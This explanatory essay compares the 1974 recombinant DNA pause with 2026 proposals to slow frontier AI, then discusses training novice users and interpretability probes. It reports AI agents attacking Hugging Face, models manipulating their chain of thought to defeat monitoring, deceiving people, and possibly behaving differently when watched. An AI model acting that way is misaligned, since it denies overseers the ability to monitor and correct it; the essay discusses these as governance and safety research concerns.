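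- making plasmids that could give bacteria a resistance to antibiotics, or an ability to produce toxins, that they did not already have
- joining DNA from animal viruses, including tumour viruses, to DNA that can copy itself in bacteria.

They asked researchers only to think carefully before joining other animal DNA to a plasmid. They acknowledged that their concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that some worthwhile experiments would have to wait or might never happen.

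In the letter, Berg's group set unusually clear conditions for ending the pause. Scientists were to wait until they had evaluated the hazards better or had adequate ways to stop the new molecules from spreading. The group asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of the research, to set up a committee that would test the hazards, develop containment methods and write guidelines. It also called for an international meeting early the next year. Cohen and Boyer signed the letter although they had as much to gain as anyone from carrying on. Many scientists protested, but according to the National Library of Medicine everyone observed the pause.

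### Containment matched to estimated risk

In February 1975 about 150 scientists from several countries met for four days at the Asilomar conference centre in California, together with lawyers and 16 journalists. The previous seven months had brought little new evidence about the hazards. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975), in *Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, wrote that the hazards had proved extremely difficult to evaluate, and gave this ignorance as the reason for caution. Most participants still agreed that the work should go on, because they thought they could contain it even without knowing how dangerous it was.

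Under their rule, the higher the estimated risk, the stricter the containment had to be. They expected the first estimates to be partly intuitive, so precautions would start strict and change as people learned more.

| Estimated risk | Example | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Joining DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes in nature | Laboratory coats, no eating or drinking, prompt disinfection |
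| Low | DNA from cold-blooded animals | No sucking liquids up by mouth, restricted access, enclosed cabinets for work that makes fine droplets |
| Moderate | DNA from warm-blooded animals | Gloves, air pressure below that of the corridor, bacteria that grow poorly outside the laboratory |
| High | Making a virulent human germ resistant to a useful antibiotic | Air locks, showers on leaving, treated waste, bacteria shown to grow only in the laboratory |

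A few experiments stayed off limits, including work with DNA from highly dangerous germs, work with genes for toxins, and cultures of more than ten litres that could make something harmful.

The NIH turned these recommendations into guidelines in July 1976, with four levels of physical containment (P1 to P4) and three of biological containment (EK1 to EK3). Biological containment meant using bacteria that could barely live outside the laboratory. Roy Curtiss and his colleagues at the University of Alabama, for example, bred a strain that could not build its cell wall without a chemical that the human gut does not supply.

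At the EK2 level, only about one bacterium in 100 million was expected to survive outside the laboratory. A litre of dense culture contains roughly a trillion bacteria, so if someone spilled it the expected number of survivors would be

10¹² × 10⁻⁸ = 10,000

This helps explain why Berg and colleagues considered large cultures riskier than small ones. If physical barriers also let out only one bacterium in a million, the expected number of survivors falls to 0.01. Multiplying the two probabilities is reasonable because a technician's carelessness does not affect whether a bacterium with a defective cell wall can survive outside the lab.

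To cause harm, a survivor would still have had to spread, and its new DNA would have had to make someone ill. Nobody knew how likely those steps were, but the guidelines did not depend on knowing that. Biologists could keep working because they had made an earlier step rare.

### The evidence for relaxing the rules

Direct evidence about the hazards came only after the work had resumed. In 1977 specialists in infectious disease met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, to review what was known about K-12, the strain of *E. coli* that most laboratories used. K-12 had lived in laboratories since 1922 and had lost much of what a bacterium needs to settle in the gut. Volunteers who swallowed it soon stopped excreting it. The specialists concluded that foreign DNA was very unlikely to make K-12 cause epidemics.

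Malcolm Martin and Wallace Rowe of the NIH led a more direct test. Their group worked under P4 conditions and inserted the DNA of polyoma, a virus that causes tumours in rodents, into K-12. They then gave the living bacteria to mice by mouth and by injection. In 1979 they reported that the bacteria had not infected the mice, although a tiny amount of the virus itself would have infected them. Biologists had meanwhile discovered that most animal genes contain stretches that bacteria cannot edit out, so bacteria that pick up such a gene usually can't make its protein.

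The NIH began relaxing its guidelines in 1979, and within a few years most work with E. coli K-12 needed only ordinary laboratory precautions. The evidence was limited, because the Falmouth review addressed epidemics and did not rule out illness in a single worker, and the mouse experiment covered only one virus. But all of it suggested that the risk was lower than feared, and no one had reported an illness caused by recombinant DNA.

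James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, later called the pause a mistake. With hindsight the danger was small, but the pause delayed little research, because it lasted seven months and covered a minority of experiments. It ended before anyone knew how dangerous the experiments were. Scientists used the pause to agree on containment, which then gave them time to find out.

### A narrow agenda

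The organisers of the Asilomar meeting limited it to laboratory safety. They left out biological weapons and the alteration of human genes, although both were being debated at the time. *Shifting Values and Shifting Risks* quotes a medical magazine from 1973 that described human genetic engineering as "widely discussed by layman and scientists alike". According to *A Controversy On Tape*, people were also asking whether it was ethical to move genes between species at all. The participants would probably not have reached agreement in four days if they had taken up these subjects, but by leaving them out, the scientists decided for everyone what the meeting would cover.

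Critics also objected that the people judging how dangerous the experiments were also wanted to do them. The NIH both funded the research and wrote the rules for it. Its main sanction was to withhold funding, which had no effect on companies that used their own money. Members of Congress proposed laws, but none passed.

In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held up the riskier experiments at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology for several months while a panel of mostly laypeople studied the matter. The panel then allowed the work with a few extra precautions. Residents with no training in biology had come to much the same view as the experts, which suggests that a more public process would not necessarily have ended the research.

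### The calls to slow AI

On 28 July 2026, 52 years and two days after Berg's letter, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reports that 1,134 people had signed on the first day, including employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Willison later counted 1,324 signatories, including Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist.

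The AI employees asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" needed to control the pace of automated AI research. Their statement, quoted in Reece (2026), says society "may need the option to buy time". The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that they did not ask anyone to stop. Berg's group, by contrast, had asked colleagues to put off named experiments immediately.

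Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the obstacle to a slowdown. In a prisoner's dilemma, two players do better if both cooperate than if both defect, but each does better by defecting, whatever the other does. If all the AI companies slowed down, each would keep its position and they would all be safer. But a company that slowed down alone would lose ground, so every company has a reason to continue.

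In a September essay, "An Alien Mind", Pachocki wrote that developers were losing one of their main ways of checking whether a model is doing what people asked: reading its chain of thought. The newest models can manipulate that text, and can sometimes finish complicated tasks without producing any. He expected progress to depend increasingly on how much developers could trust their monitoring. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) quotes Pachocki's view that no company had solved these problems well enough to keep "scaling at maximum speed for much longer". He hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common until there were industry-wide safety standards.

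About a week later, Amodei published his own essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), which gave two reasons for slowing down. First, AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors (recursive self-improvement), and progress had become much faster since the summer. Second, OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face in July, and he feared that a more capable group of agents could do catastrophic damage within 6 to 12 months.

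Amodei thought the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense, because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour. He compared studying them to experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. Current models can deceive people and break into computers, so researchers can study how such behaviour arises and how to prevent it. Amodei believed that an extra year or two of this work before models reached critical levels of capability would greatly reduce the risk.

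He proposed three steps. Outside evaluators would work inside each company with access like an employee's, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits, and governments would seek a wider agreement that included authoritarian states. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk supported him, but Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Musk thought research itself was unlikely to slow, although companies could keep new capabilities from the public.

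### What the companies held back

OpenAI had already paused some frontier training by then and moved resources to safety, according to an August report by Heath (2026), *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*. The company's account, *Path to Astra*, says it restarted its largest planned run on 28 August. OpenAI began a broader pause in late September after further incidents. Anthropic followed in November with measures that Amodei said were not a response to any incident.

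| Company | What it held back | When it resumes |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Training by reinforcement learning to prepare its latest models for release | After two weeks; the largest planned run waited longer |
| OpenAI, September | Other training, testing and tool use by its most capable models | When the company is confident in additional safeguards |
| Anthropic, November | The main training of its next frontier model | In January, or later if the company is not satisfied with its progress |
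| Anthropic, November | General release of new frontier models | When it has become better at detecting misuse |
| Anthropic, November | Use of a new frontier model in research on later ones, except for safety work | After 14 days |

It is unclear whether OpenAI's September pause is over, according to Webtekno's *OpenAI, "Yapay Zekâyı Yavaşlatma" Çağrısında Anthropic'e Destek Verdi*, a Turkish report from December. The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* quotes OpenAI as saying that the pause came "at a real competitive cost". The company also temporarily stopped a quarter of its production engineering projects so that the engineers could work on security, Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover* reports.

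Anthropic has given more detail about its delay. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* says the company moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security, planned to move more than a hundred others, and found and fixed over 18,000 security problems in its own systems. The count shows that the work was real, but nobody can say how much safer the company has become without knowing how serious the problems were or how many remain.

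The 14-day wait works differently from the other measures, by giving people time to study a new model before it helps to build the next one. Amodei compares the wait to a control rod in a reactor because it slows this loop, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the company may lengthen the wait over time. Amodei wants Congress to require 60 to 90 days.

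Some of the delays in 2026 were involuntary. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic suspended two models for several weeks to comply with US export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 because of officials' concerns. A government can therefore stop a release if it has the legal power to do so and is willing to use that power.

### The case against slowing down

The governments with the most influence over AI did not welcome Amodei's proposal. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown because "whoever wins AI wins", and that China dismissed it as a "Cold War playbook". According to ETV Bharat, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its models over safety and security concerns. There would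 be less reason for an industry-wide slowdown if every company did this when it needed to, but each would have to notice the danger in time and accept what it would lose by delaying.

The fear of losing to rivals has some basis. Freedom Bunker reports that Google released four models in its Gemini 4 series between mid-October and 18 November, while its competitors were holding back. Amodei says the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. On those figures, a company that paused for six months could lose its lead, and a company that had not paused would then have the most capable model. Amodei called even a six-week delay "very substantial".

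Pachocki thought the strongest argument for training much smarter models quickly was the need to build defences against dangerous AI. Kahn calls this circular, since it answers the danger of powerful AI with more powerful AI. The argument has some merit, because a model that finds flaws in software helps the people who repair it, and attackers will probably get similar models from someone. But defenders also need time to make the repairs. That is a reason to give them early access to a new model and delay its general release, but it doesn't require developing the next model as soon as possible.

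People also learn from using a technology, as steamboat crews and the makers of rotavirus vaccines did. Amodei's complaint about the 2023 proposal rests on the same idea, that a pause can come too early for researchers to know what to look for. Researchers in 2026 already have plenty to study, because they have not explained the behaviour of the current models, and delaying the next model would not take those away. That answers the objection that a pause today would also come too early because the models of 2028 will be far more advanced.

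Other critics think the proposals do too little. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* reports that Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI too powerful for people to control. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, grants that commercial pressure makes the risks worse, but asks why the industry should police itself when Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Critics made the same complaint about Asilomar, though far less money was involved then. Amodei accepts part of this complaint, saying that self-regulation is not enough and that compliance should be compulsory, as it is in aviation. But in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects a full stop, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

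### How the two cases differ

More laboratories could do recombinant DNA experiments in 1974 than can train a frontier model today, so the number of actors doesn't explain why the biologists found it easier to stop. The biologists had a common funder, the NIH, which paid for the vast majority of the American work and could refuse to pay for more. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and their Chinese rivals have no common funder with that power.

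The biologists also had less to lose by pausing. At the time of Asilomar, the technique had no practical application, although Stanford had filed for a patent on it in November 1974, during the pause, and Boyer co-founded Genentech in 1976. Investors are now funding the research that Pachocki worries about. Recursive Superintelligence, a start-up working on AI that improves itself, has raised $650 million, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI top scientist urges ‘extreme caution’ with pace of AI*.

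Nobody inspected laboratories in 1974 to see whether they were keeping to the pause, and a forbidden experiment would have been easy to hide. But a biologist gained little from a result he could not publish, whereas an AI company can profit from a model it keeps secret by using it to write code or design the next one. Training needs large data centres, which are hard to hide, but an outsider can't see whether the chips inside are training a new model or running existing ones for customers. A company's motives for pausing are also hard to judge. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that, in the week Altman told his staff he was considering a joint pause with rivals, OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its most expensive plan because it was short of computing power.

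Evaluators inside the companies are meant to fill this gap. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge* reports that six researchers from METR, an organisation that tests AI models, have had access at Anthropic similar to an employee's since mid-October. The newsletter writer thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports the idea but says that companies have given evaluators less access than they promised, partly to protect trade secrets.

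### What would have to be learned

Berg's group said at the start that its pause would end once there was either a better estimate of the hazard or adequate containment. The AI companies have been less definite. Anthropic will resume training when it is satisfied with its progress, and OpenAI will do so when it is confident in its safeguards. In both cases, the company that wants to continue also decides whether it has learned enough. Amodei would like an agency to block models that pass certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety, but he has not said what those levels should be.

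OpenAI has suggested a way to measure capability. On 30 November it proposed thresholds based on perplexity, which describes how well a model predicts text. To calculate it, developers average the training error, −ln p, over all the words of a text:

perplexity = e^(average of −ln p)

If a model gives every correct word a probability of 0.25, its perplexity is 4, as though it were choosing among four equally likely words each time. At a probability of 0.5, its perplexity is 2, so lower perplexity means better prediction. According to InfoCom, Pachocki concedes that the figures are hard to compare between companies and don't capture the gains a model makes by reasoning in steps. Outsiders can't verify OpenAI's figures because the company calculates them with its internal code. There is also no reason to expect models to become dangerous at a particular perplexity.

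OpenAI's proposed condition for passing the first threshold, that people can still monitor the model, is more promising. It resembles the containment half of Berg's condition, since monitoring can work without a full explanation of the model. Developers could test monitoring by having a model secretly attempt forbidden actions and counting how many the monitors catch. The result would depend on the model really trying to succeed undetected, a problem that disabled bacteria did not pose.

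How much time a pause gains depends on how far it slows the work. If developers cut the rate of progress by a fraction s for a time T, they gain

time gained = s × T

A complete stop for six weeks gains at most six weeks. To gain the year or two that Amodei hopes for, the whole industry would have to work at half speed for two to four years. By his earlier forecasts, reliable interpretability would come three to nine years after very powerful AI, and six weeks is about 4% of three years. The gain may be even smaller, because a company can keep buying chips and improving its methods during a pause and then catch up quickly.

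Six weeks can be enough for a smaller job, such as fixing known security flaws or checking that an alarm reaches someone who can stop a training run. Engineers can define success in such work beforehand, and an outsider can check whether they achieved it. Learning why a model deceives people is research, and nobody can promise when it will produce an answer. A pause for that purpose needs some limit on what developers may do if they still don't know by January.

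## Powerful tools in inexperienced hands

A pause gives AI developers time to study their models, but most users of those models have had little or no training. Writers on AI often compare these users to children or apprentices who have got hold of something too powerful for them. If the comparison is right, the obvious remedy is to teach people before they use the technology, as most countries do with cars.

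### The apprentice and the bomb

In his 1960 article, Wiener used the fable of the sorcerer's apprentice, a boy who makes a broom carry water while his master is away and then cannot stop it. The boy is close to drowning when the sorcerer comes home. Wiener added that if the boy had needed to look up the right charm in his master's books, he might have drowned before he found it. This fits Wiener's argument about machines that work faster than people can respond.

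The philosopher Nick Bostrom chose a bleaker image in *Superintelligence* (2014), a book about machines far more intelligent than people. He compared humanity to small children playing with a bomb. The sensible thing would be to put it down and find an adult, but in a passage that Chace quotes in a review of the book, Bostrom adds: "Nor is there a grown-up in sight." According to *Superintelligence 29*, a reading group's notes on the last chapter, he imagined a large group of children who each hold a trigger. In such a group the good sense of a typical child is not much protection. If 100 children each have a 1% chance of pressing their trigger, independently of one another, the chance that at least one of them does so is

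1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

People use the two images almost interchangeably, although they support different claims. The apprentice lacks a skill that the sorcerer has, so the sorcerer can stop the broom as soon as he walks in. If AI is like the broom, experienced people can teach beginners and withhold the most powerful systems until they have learned. In Bostrom's image, humanity as a whole is the novice, including the people who built the bomb, so nobody is qualified to teach. Training users would then help little, and safety would depend on research or on leaving the bomb alone.

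Evidence for one claim is often poor evidence for the other. Office workers' misuse of a chatbot does not show that its developers have lost control of it, and an expert who handles today's models well may be no better prepared than anyone else for a much more capable one. Wiener used the story of the apprentice, but his own view was closer to the claim about humanity. According to a 2015 article in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine, he expected technology to go wrong at times even in the hands of the most responsible engineers, because nobody can fully predict how it will interact with its surroundings.

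Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at Baidu Research, thought worries like Bostrom's were premature. In an interview quoted in *Superintelligence 29*, he said that he did not work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason that he did not work on overpopulation on Mars, since both problems might be hundreds of years away. So long a delay looks much less plausible now that AI agents have broken into other companies' systems, even if those agents are far from what Bostrom had in mind. Bostrom's image of children with a bomb has a weakness unrelated to timing, which is that children cannot practise with a bomb, whereas people use AI every day and can learn from its smaller failures.

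### How learner drivers get a licence

Driving is a good test of the claim about individuals because it takes skill, beginners plainly lack that skill, and officials have counted crashes for decades. Masten (2011) notes in *National Study of Teen Driver Licensing Systems* that American drivers aged 16 and 17 have higher crash rates than any other age group.

Between 1996 and 2011 every American state adopted some form of graduated licensing, according to NIH's *Graduated drivers licensing programs reduce fatal teen crashes* (2011). Fell, Jones and colleagues (2011), in *An Evaluation of Graduated Driver Licensing Effects on Fatal Crash Involvements*, describe a system that has three phases in almost all states:

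1. The learner drives only under supervision.
2. The learner may drive alone, but not late at night, or not with several young passengers, or neither.
3. The driver receives a full licence.

The idea is that beginners gain experience where mistakes are less likely to be fatal, before they drive in riskier conditions.

The best-known evaluation, *Graduated driver licensing and fatal crashes involving 16- to 19-year-old drivers* (Masten, Foss and Marshall, 2011), used quarterly figures on fatal crashes in all 50 states and the District of Columbia from 1986 to 2007. States changed their laws at different times, so the study could compare places and periods with and without graduated licensing. Another national study, *Graduated licensing laws and fatal crashes of teenage drivers*, compared strong laws with weak ones. It used the crash rate of drivers aged 30 to 59 to account for other influences,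 such as changes in the roads or the economy.

| Evaluation | Comparison | Age of drivers | Difference in fatal crash rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masten and colleagues | Graduated licensing against none | 16 | 26% lower |
| Masten and colleagues | Graduated licensing against none | 18 | 12% higher |
| *Graduated licensing laws and fatal crashes of teenage drivers* | Laws rated good against laws rated poor | 15–17 | 30% lower |
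| *Graduated licensing laws and fatal crashes of teenage drivers* | Laws rated fair against laws rated poor | 15–17 | 11% lower |
| NIH, on three studies it funded | Graduated licensing against none | 16–17 | 8% to 14% lower |

The increase at 18 offsets part of the gain. Across all drivers aged 16 to 19, Masten and colleagues found a difference of only about 3%, which could have been due to chance. In *Licensing programs reduce deaths among youngest drivers* (UNC Gillings School of Global Public Health, 2011), Marshall still maintained that the programmes work. Foss added that programmes restricting both night driving and passengers had much larger benefits at 16 without a correspondingly large increase at 18.

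One possible reason for the increase is that 18-year-olds had less driving experience by then. Another is that the rules apply only to people under 18, so a teenager can avoid them by waiting. The study could not determine which was responsible.

It also measured crashes per teenager and not per mile, which makes it hard to know how much anyone learned:

fatal crashes per teenager = miles driven per teenager × fatal crashes per mile

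For example, if the rules cut driving by 20% and made each mile 7.5% safer, the rate would fall to 0.8 × 0.925 = 0.74 of its earlier level, a 26% reduction. Most of that reduction would come from less driving, so restrictions can save lives even before they improve anyone's driving.

None of these rules requires a learner to know how an engine works. They address the dangers of darkness, distraction and inexperience, which new drivers face however well they understand the car's mechanics. Driving therefore supports the view that users need operator's understanding and can leave mechanistic understanding to others. But the comparison with AI is limited, because a new driver soon finds out if she has braked too late, while a beginner using an AI model may not find out that it has misled him.

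### A laboratory trial with novices

The most direct evidence about what AI does for novices comes from biology, where governments and AI companies fear that it could help untrained people make dangerous organisms. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested how AI assistance affected novices' performance in a real laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, between June and August 2025.

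The researchers recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with no more than two weeks' hands-on experience of the main techniques. Everyone had four hours of training in using AI models. The researchers then randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous requests.

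Over eight weeks, the participants worked on five tasks that together represented the work of making a virus. The researchers set goals but gave no instructions, and the judges did not know which group had produced the results. The main measure was how many participants completed the three core tasks.

In the AI group, 4 of 77 people (5.2%) did so, compared with 5 of 76 (6.6%) in the internet group. The ratio of the two rates was

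(4 ÷ 77) ÷ (5 ÷ 76) = 0.79

The 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three quarters or more than doubling it. It therefore does not show that AI was useless or a hindrance. With one more success in the AI group and one fewer in the internet group, the ratio would have been 1.23.

The trial was too small because the tasks proved much harder than expected. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, and a separate panel of experts and skilled forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

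Other results suggest that AI helped a little. In a task that involved growing cells, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the internet group, a difference just short of the usual standard of statistical significance. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner. The researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of these steps, more of the AI group than of the internet group got that far. In an unplanned analysis that pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

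Even that estimate is modest for models that outperformed experts on written biology tests. Hong and colleagues suggest that an expert knows what to ask and notices wrong answers, whereas a novice may do neither. The models often made mistakes in the task that depended most on exact genetic detail. The AI group requested materials sooner but was no better at requesting the correct ones.

Participants with AI came to think it helped them less than they had first believed, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped. Both groups rated YouTube as their most useful resource, probably because a video can show what careful handwork looks like. Participants who used AI more did no better in the cell task than those who used it less.

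Operator's understanding of an AI model therefore includes knowing enough about a subject to judge the model's answers, as well as knowing which buttons to press and how to word a request. Beginners turn to AI because they lack that subject knowledge, and four hours of general training could not supply it.

Hong and colleagues caution against treating the result as an estimate of the worst case, because both the models and people's skill in using them will improve. Companies have since released far more capable models. The trial left out some of the work that a real project would need, such as obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, so completing all the tasks would not show that a participant could carry out such a project alone. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, helped fund the trial and had a representative on its advisory board, but had no authority over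 the design.

Biology also complicates the comparison with learner drivers. Training makes drivers less dangerous to others, but training someone who intends to make a biological weapon removes the protection that their incompetence gives everyone else. Some AI laws require training for users, which may reduce accidents but does nothing about people who mean harm.

### Can people lose skills by using AI?

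Licensing is based on the idea that practice builds skill, but practice with AI might erode it if people stop doing for themselves what the software does for them. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for growths in the bowel. AI software can mark suspicious areas on the screen during the examination.

In 2025 Budzyń and colleagues reported on colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors at four centres in Poland did without AI. They compared how often the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in the three months before the centres introduced AI software and the three months after. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, the share of examinations in which they found one fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. If the fall was real, then in about 6 of every 100 unaided examinations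 doctors would have missed a growth they would have found before.

But the researchers did not assign doctors or patients at random. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas, or something else at the centres may have changed. The review found no other study with direct evidence of this kind of loss.

A Norwegian trial has since found a different result. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table shows the share of colonoscopies in which they found at least one growth of 5 millimetres or more.

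| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they used it but made no clear difference to the more experienced ones. After the researchers took it away, neither group did significantly better or worse than at the start.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. After adjusting for differences between patients, Budzyń and colleagues estimated that the odds of finding an adenoma fell to 0.69 times their earlier level, with a 95% interval of 0.53 to 0.89. The figure for the experienced Norwegian doctors was 0.93, with an interval of 0.76 to 1.12. Both results are consistent with a modest loss, although the studies measured detection of different kinds of growth. The Polish doctors were also still using AI in their other examinations,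 and Pedersen and colleagues suggest that skill may dip while a doctor works with AI and return once she stops.

The Norwegian trial has its own weaknesses. Doctors judged the size of the growths by eye, and some of the less experienced ones did very few examinations in the last phase, in one case only 14. They had also gained more than a year of experience since the first phase and might have improved more without AI, but the trial had no comparison group to test this.

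The evidence does not establish that AI permanently reduces people's skill, but there is little sign that AI teaches them either. The less experienced Norwegian doctors did better with the software on, but most of that gain did not clearly carry over when it was off. A hospital that wants its doctors to manage when the software fails would be wise to have them do some examinations without it and keep measuring the results.

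### What a driving licence takes for granted

A learner driver usually sits beside someone who has driven for many years, but few people have used any particular AI model for more than a few months, and those who have do not necessarily know what to teach. In the laboratory trial, heavier use of AI did not predict success, so a novice could not safely have chosen a teacher by how often that person used AI.

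A car also changes little while someone learns to drive it, whereas two new models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, became available to participants during the eight-week laboratory trial. Some habits, such as checking a claim against another source, carry over from one model to the next, but knowledge of a model's particular weaknesses may not. A user who has learned to trust a model with one kind of question could be wrong to trust its successor with the same kind.

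Car crashes and biological weapons also cause different kinds of harm. Most crashes injure only the people in or near the vehicles, while a biological weapon could cause an epidemic. UNC Gillings School of Global Public Health reports that crashes killed more than 23,000 drivers and 14,000 passengers aged 16 to 19 between 2000 and 2008. Researchers could learn which restrictions on young drivers worked because these deaths happened in thousands of separate crashes, over many years and under different state laws. They could not evaluate restrictions on access to a biological weapon by comparing the number of epidemics in different states.

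Licensing is more promising where conditions are similar to driving. A hospital could let a trainee use a fixed version of the colonoscopy software under a senior colleague, record what she finds, and then allow her to work alone. A licence to ask a chatbot about recipes would be absurd. Many uses fall between these cases, such as legal advice or computer security, where there are experienced teachers of the subject but not of the latest model.

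### When the tool chooses the steps

Participants in the laboratory trial had to carry out every step by hand, whatever the models advised, just as a driver has to turn the wheel herself. In both cases, the skill of the person using the tool had a large effect on what happened.

An agent chooses many of the steps itself. Bostrom made a similar distinction between an "oracle", which answers questions, and a "genie", which carries out commands. Quillette (2024) classes ChatGPT as an oracle at its launch in November 2022 and as a genie a year later, when OpenAI released versions that customers could connect to actions.

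Suppose an employee wants to free space on a company's server. If she asks a chatbot, it may list several folders to delete. She recognises that one of them holds the customers' backups and leaves it alone. If she instead asks an agent with permission to delete files, it may delete the backups before she sees any list. She knows the same things about the server in both cases, but with the agent, her knowledge protects the backups only if she thinks to mention them beforehand or has the agent ask before deleting anything.

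Skill still helps people who direct an agent. They have to state the goal carefully, limit what the agent can reach and know how to stop it. These skills are closer to a manager's than a driver's, and even a skilled person cannot guard against every route an agent might take. OpenAI was running the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, and few organisations have more experience with agents, so better training for the public would not have prevented the attack.

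The claim about humanity becomes more convincing here than the claim about individuals. Wiener wrote that automation leaves both the designer and the operator without an effective understanding of many of the steps by which a machine reaches its conclusions. His example was a machine that learns to fight by playing war games. If the rules for winning the game differ from what the country wants, the machine may win on points and sacrifice the country's survival. A general could operate such a machine perfectly and still cause this outcome, because the mistake would be in the goal.

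Graduated licensing might still be useful if companies applied it to agents instead of their users. An agent could start with permission only to read files, then get permission to make changes that someone can easily undo, and gain wider permissions after a long record of good behaviour. Like the limits on night driving, these restrictions would reduce the damage from mistakes even if no one could yet explain them.

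Fatal crashes increased among 18-year-olds, the age when the restrictions no longer applied, which is a reason for caution. An agent's record under tight limits may likewise be a poor guide to what it will do with more freedom, particularly if it can tell when people are watching. A teenager is also still the same person after a year's practice, whereas a company may replace the model inside an agent overnight and then have to decide which of the earlier restrictions to bring back, and for how long.

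## Looking inside AI models before release

When an agent's record is a poor guide, interpretability researchers try to learn more by studying the computation that produces its behaviour. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, point out that two models can give the same answers in every test even if one uses a sound method and the other uses a shortcut that fails in cases the tests don't cover.

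Researchers can change any number inside a model and see what happens, which no one can do with a brain. A question from Amodei helps explain the main methods: "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" A model could reach the correct answer, Austin, by first working out that the state is Texas, which appears in neither the question nor the answer. It could also reach Austin through a memorised link with Dallas.

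### Finding information with a probe

A language model processes text in a series of layers. At each layer, it represents every word as a list of numbers called activations, often thousands of them. A probe is a simple calculation that checks whether the activations contain a particular piece of information, such as the fact that a city is in Texas.

Suppose that there were only two numbers per word. A researcher runs the model on many questions about Texan cities and many about cities elsewhere, and averages the activations for each group. If the averages are (3, 1) for Texas and (1, 2) for elsewhere, the difference is

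(3, 1) − (1, 2) = (2, −1)

She uses these two figures as weights to score any new question:

score = 2 × (first activation) − 1 × (second activation)

The average Texan question scores 5 and the average question from elsewhere scores 0, so she might set the cut-off at 2.5. If the Dallas question gives activations of 2.8 and 1.2, its score is 4.4, which is above the cut-off, so the probe classifies it as Texan.

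Probes take little enough compute to run on every request. But a probe shows only that the information is present, not whether the model uses it. For example, a model might represent Texas whenever it reads about Dallas. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, it could still answer "Austin" from memory without using that representation.

### Splitting activity into features

A probe also finds only what the researcher thought to look for. Examining neurons one at a time does not solve this, because a single neuron usually responds to several unrelated things. The same neuron might be active for Texas, baseball and legal contracts. Researchers call this superposition, and it lets a model represent more concepts than it has neurons.

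A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train to untangle the mixture. It learns a long list of patterns, called features, and rewrites each set of activations as a sum of a few of them:

activations ≈ f₁ × (pattern 1) + f₂ × (pattern 2) + f₃ × (pattern 3) + …

Each f says how strongly that feature is active. Training minimises

(error in rebuilding the activations)² + λ × (f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …)

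The second part penalises the network for using many features at once, so nearly every f is zero for any given text. The constant λ sets the size of the penalty. For the Dallas question, the few active features might stand for Dallas, for Texas and for capital cities, although researchers did not specify these in advance. Researchers name a feature by examining the texts that activate it most, usually with another AI model doing much of the work.

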